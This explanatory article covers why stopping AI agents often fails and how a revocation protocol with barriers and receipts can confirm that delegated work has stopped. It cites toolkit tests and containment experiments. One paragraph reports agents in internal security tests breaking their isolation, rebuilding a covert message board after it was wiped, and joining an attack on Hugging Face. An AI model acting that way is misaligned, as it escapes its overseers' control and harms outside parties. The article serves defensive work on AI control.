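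Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard through which one agent can give tasks to another. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that the server will try to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". The task may have finished already, or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation of one A2A implementation, warns that even a status of "canceled" "does not prove that an active worker has already stopped".

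These rules are reasonable for protocols that connect to other people's systems. A remote job may be impossible to stop by the time the request arrives, and many servers couldn't meet a standard that guaranteed cancellation. But an acknowledgement of the request doesn't prove that the work has ended.

### What keeps running after a stop

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six toolkits for building agents. The tests used short scripted programs instead of language models. Each action wrote a log entry, so Khan could see whether it took effect after the stop.

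| Toolkit | Tool running at cancellation | Tool running at a timeout | Parallel action during a pause for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Finished, if on a separate thread | Finished | Took effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Finished, if on a separate thread | Stopped | Took effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Finished, if on a separate thread | Finished | Took effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Finished, if on a separate thread | Stopped, or the toolkit refused to set a timeout | Took effect |
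| CrewAI | Finished, if on a separate thread | Finished, while the caller waited past the deadline | No approval step before actions |
| LangGraph.js | Finished | Finished | Took effect |

A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside the rest, and Python toolkits commonly use one for tools that would otherwise block everything else. In all five Python toolkits, a tool running in a thread still took effect after the caller learned that the run had been cancelled. Tools written to give up control while they wait stopped cleanly in the three Python toolkits where Khan tested them. An operator who presses "cancel" can't normally see which kind of tool is running.

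The last column describes a different failure. When one branch of a program paused for approval, an action on a parallel branch took effect while the person was still deciding, so rejecting the request came too late to prevent it. This is a fault if the person expects the pause to cover the whole run, which LangGraph's documentation suggests by describing it as pausing "graph execution".

Khan then let four models choose the actions in LangGraph, on three tasks picked because they tend to produce parallel actions. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. These rates don't carry over to ordinary work. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, the two models Khan tested mostly made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem. When they request changes together, the toolkit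 doesn't hold back the parallel action during the pause.

Khan found 13 public reports of users running into related failures. Six concerned actions repeated after a pause, five concerned several approvals pending at once, and two concerned work that continued after cancellation. None described a parallel action taking effect while someone was deciding, though people may not notice when that happens.

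In Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, a tool needed to report back regularly in order to be stopped. When it did, it received the cancellation and stopped before it had any effect. Without these reports, the same tool finished its work after the cancellation had reached the caller.

Stopping an agent also does not stop other agents from acting on output they have already read. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, tested this in a smart home, where a planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a faulty entry. An alert identified the schedule as the source of the fault 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. With no intervention, the assistant sent 13 faulty lamp commands per run after the alert. Blocking the schedule at its source did not reduce that number, because the assistant had already read the schedule.

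Clearing the queue would not have helped much either. Across seven other workflows, 76 harmful actions were still preventable when the alert came, but agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would come from tasks that hadn't run yet.

Zhan and colleagues' own system, Airlock, records which agent has read what and stops only the affected work. In the smart home, it blocked every faulty lamp command after the alert, but with its default setting it did no better than shutting down the assistant's whole team. Its advantage appeared in workflows that mixed healthy and faulty work, where the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph either contained at most a third of the faults or preserved at most 16% of the healthy work without redoing it.

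Zhan and colleagues also describe a real failure to stop agents, at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents in internal security tests were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they used their credentials for a shared software repository to turn it into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, new agents had built another board, and about 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents held the credentials legitimately, so stopping the old agents presumably left the new ones with the same access.

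### Closing every path

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the toolkit that every action must pass through, and it blocked all the late actions in the tests. Zhu and Wang address the wider problem of a permission that has spread across several services. They call the original permission a root, and their protocol ends it in these steps:

1. **Retire the root.** A central ledger marks Dana's permission as ended. In the same step it fixes the list of services that work under her permission can reach, and the list of messages already sent under it.
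2. **Stop new grants.** The ledger now refuses to issue, pass on, reactivate or widen any permission that relies on Dana's. The worker can still use the permission it already has.
3. **Place barriers.** Every service that can make an effect lasting starts refusing actions that rely on the retired permission. The hotel's booking service, for example, would refuse the worker's request.
4. **Account for remaining work and messages.** Each service reports the tasks, timers, credentials and reservations that relied on Dana's permission, and what became of each message.
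5. **Give an answer.** A separate program checks the signed reports and answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

The services can't all put up their barriers at the same instant, so the worker might book the rooms after step 1 but before the hotel puts up its barrier. The protocol accepts this booking, but the hotel must issue a receipt for it and show that it can't lead to any further action under Dana's permission. Each service compares the booking and the barrier only within its own log, so the services' clocks don't have to agree for this step.

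A check that every queue is empty can miss a message in transit. Service P might correctly report an empty queue just before it sends a message, and service Q might correctly do the same just before the message arrives. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique ID and requires exactly one recorded outcome for each message sent: a listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the receiving side enforces. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

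The answer is "stopped" only if every listed service has a barrier and nothing is unaccounted for. It is "not stopped" if the reports show that something specific is still live, such as a message in transit, even if other reports are missing. It is "cannot tell" if nothing is known to be live but evidence is missing or contradictory.

"Stopped" means that Dana's permission can't cause any new lasting effect at the listed services. The worker may still be running, and earlier bookings may still stand. Cancelling a booking that the hotel accepted before its barrier is a new action and needs its own permission.

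### Why a timeout is not an answer

Suppose the hotel's service doesn't respond for an hour. It may have lost the message, or it may still have the message and book the rooms once it is running again. Dana's software gets no reply in either case, so if it always reported "stopped" after an hour, it would sometimes be wrong. Zhu and Wang prove more generally that no method limited to such evidence can always give the right answer.

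Under MCP, the agent's software should cancel a request that times out and stop waiting for a response. This frees up resources but doesn't show whether the server has stopped.

If the receiving service enforces an expiry, elapsed time is evidence that a message can no longer take effect. For example, if the booking service refuses any message more than an hour old, the message can no longer cause a booking once an hour has passed, plus an allowance for clock errors and delays.

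The protocol therefore fails closed, and if a service never comes back online, the answer can stay at "cannot tell" forever. The company can cut off its connection to that service or ask a person to investigate, but it is not allowed to change the answer to "stopped" just because a long time has passed.

### A worker with two owners

The remote worker may also serve Omar, who runs another team. Shutting it down when Dana withdraws her permission would stop Omar's work too. But if the company leaves the worker running because Omar still authorises it, the worker might use his permission to complete Dana's bookings.

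To avoid both errors, the protocol records two things about each piece of work: every minimal set of permissions that would be enough for it, and the set it currently relies on. The truth maintenance systems described earlier kept similar records of which facts could support a conclusion. The worker might have four tasks:

| Task | Sufficient permission | Currently relies on | After Dana withdraws |
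|---|---|---|---|
| Book rooms for Dana's event | Dana's | Dana's | The barrier refuses it |
| Hire a van for Omar's team | Omar's | Omar's | It continues |
| Book a hall that both teams will use | Either one | Dana's | The barrier refuses it unless the task switches to Omar's permission |
| Order equipment from a joint budget | Both together | Both | The barrier refuses it |

Even if Omar's permission would be enough for the hall booking, the system must make a new authorisation decision, using a current permission from him, before the booking can switch to it. The switch must leave the remaining operation unchanged and may not allow any wider effects. It happens in one indivisible step and produces a receipt that works only once. Changing the owner's name on the task is not enough, and subtasks don't inherit the switch unless it explicitly covers them.

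Under these rules, Omar's permission covers the hall, but he may no longer want it now that Dana has dropped out. If the booking is expensive, the company should ask him.

Recording alternatives also requires the services to keep much more history than a list of current permissions. Experiments by Choi and colleagues showed that such a list is not enough to determine what a revocation ends.

### Seventeen test cases

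Zhu and Wang built a version of the protocol with a ledger stored in a file, a separate worker process and a simulated service. In the main comparison, the worker scheduled an action, acknowledged its cancellation and then attempted it anyway.

| Intervention | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Root permission retired, but no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
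| Root permission retired and barrier in place | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, after the ledger restarts | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a program that had loaded the ledger before the change | 1 | Refused |

The worker had scheduled the action beforehand in every case, so the difference came from the barrier, not from when the work began. Retiring the permission centrally was not enough because the worker already had what it needed to act.

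The other ten cases covered the remaining rules. Two with missing evidence ended in "cannot tell", and two with an open task or a message in transit ended in "not stopped". In the case with two owners, the work continued only after it switched to the second owner's current permission. When a task needed both permissions and presented only one, the service refused it.

All 17 cases had the outcomes that Zhu and Wang had registered. They wrote a separate checking program, with its own list of expected outcomes and no code from the system it checked. The checker agreed on all 17 cases and rejected all 44 records that they had altered. In one alteration, they moved the sending of a message to after the permission had ended. They recalculated each altered record's digital fingerprints, so the checker had to detect that the events broke the rules, not just that someone had edited the file.

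These results show that the program follows its own rules in cases its authors designed. The tests involved no network and no live MCP, A2A or token service, so they don't measure how often the protocol would work in practice. The claim that the method works across many services rests on proofs that assume every service enforces its barrier and reports truthfully.

The proofs also assume that the list of services is complete. The answer is "cannot tell" if a listed service reports nothing useful, but it could be a false "stopped" if a service is missing from the list. An employee had made the connection to Context.ai in the Vercel breach, so it could easily have been missing from such a list.

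A service that offers only MCP or A2A cancellation can't support a "stopped" answer either, because acknowledging a cancellation request doesn't count as evidence that the work has stopped. For an agent that depends on such services, the protocol would return "cannot tell" until those services add barriers and receipts.

A controller can correctly report that it cannot tell whether a fault is contained and still fail to prevent harm. When Zhan and colleagues ran Airlock with 63 agents, records reached its central controller tens of seconds late. The controller never wrongly declared a fault contained, but faulty actions took effect after the alert in 21 of 22 runs.
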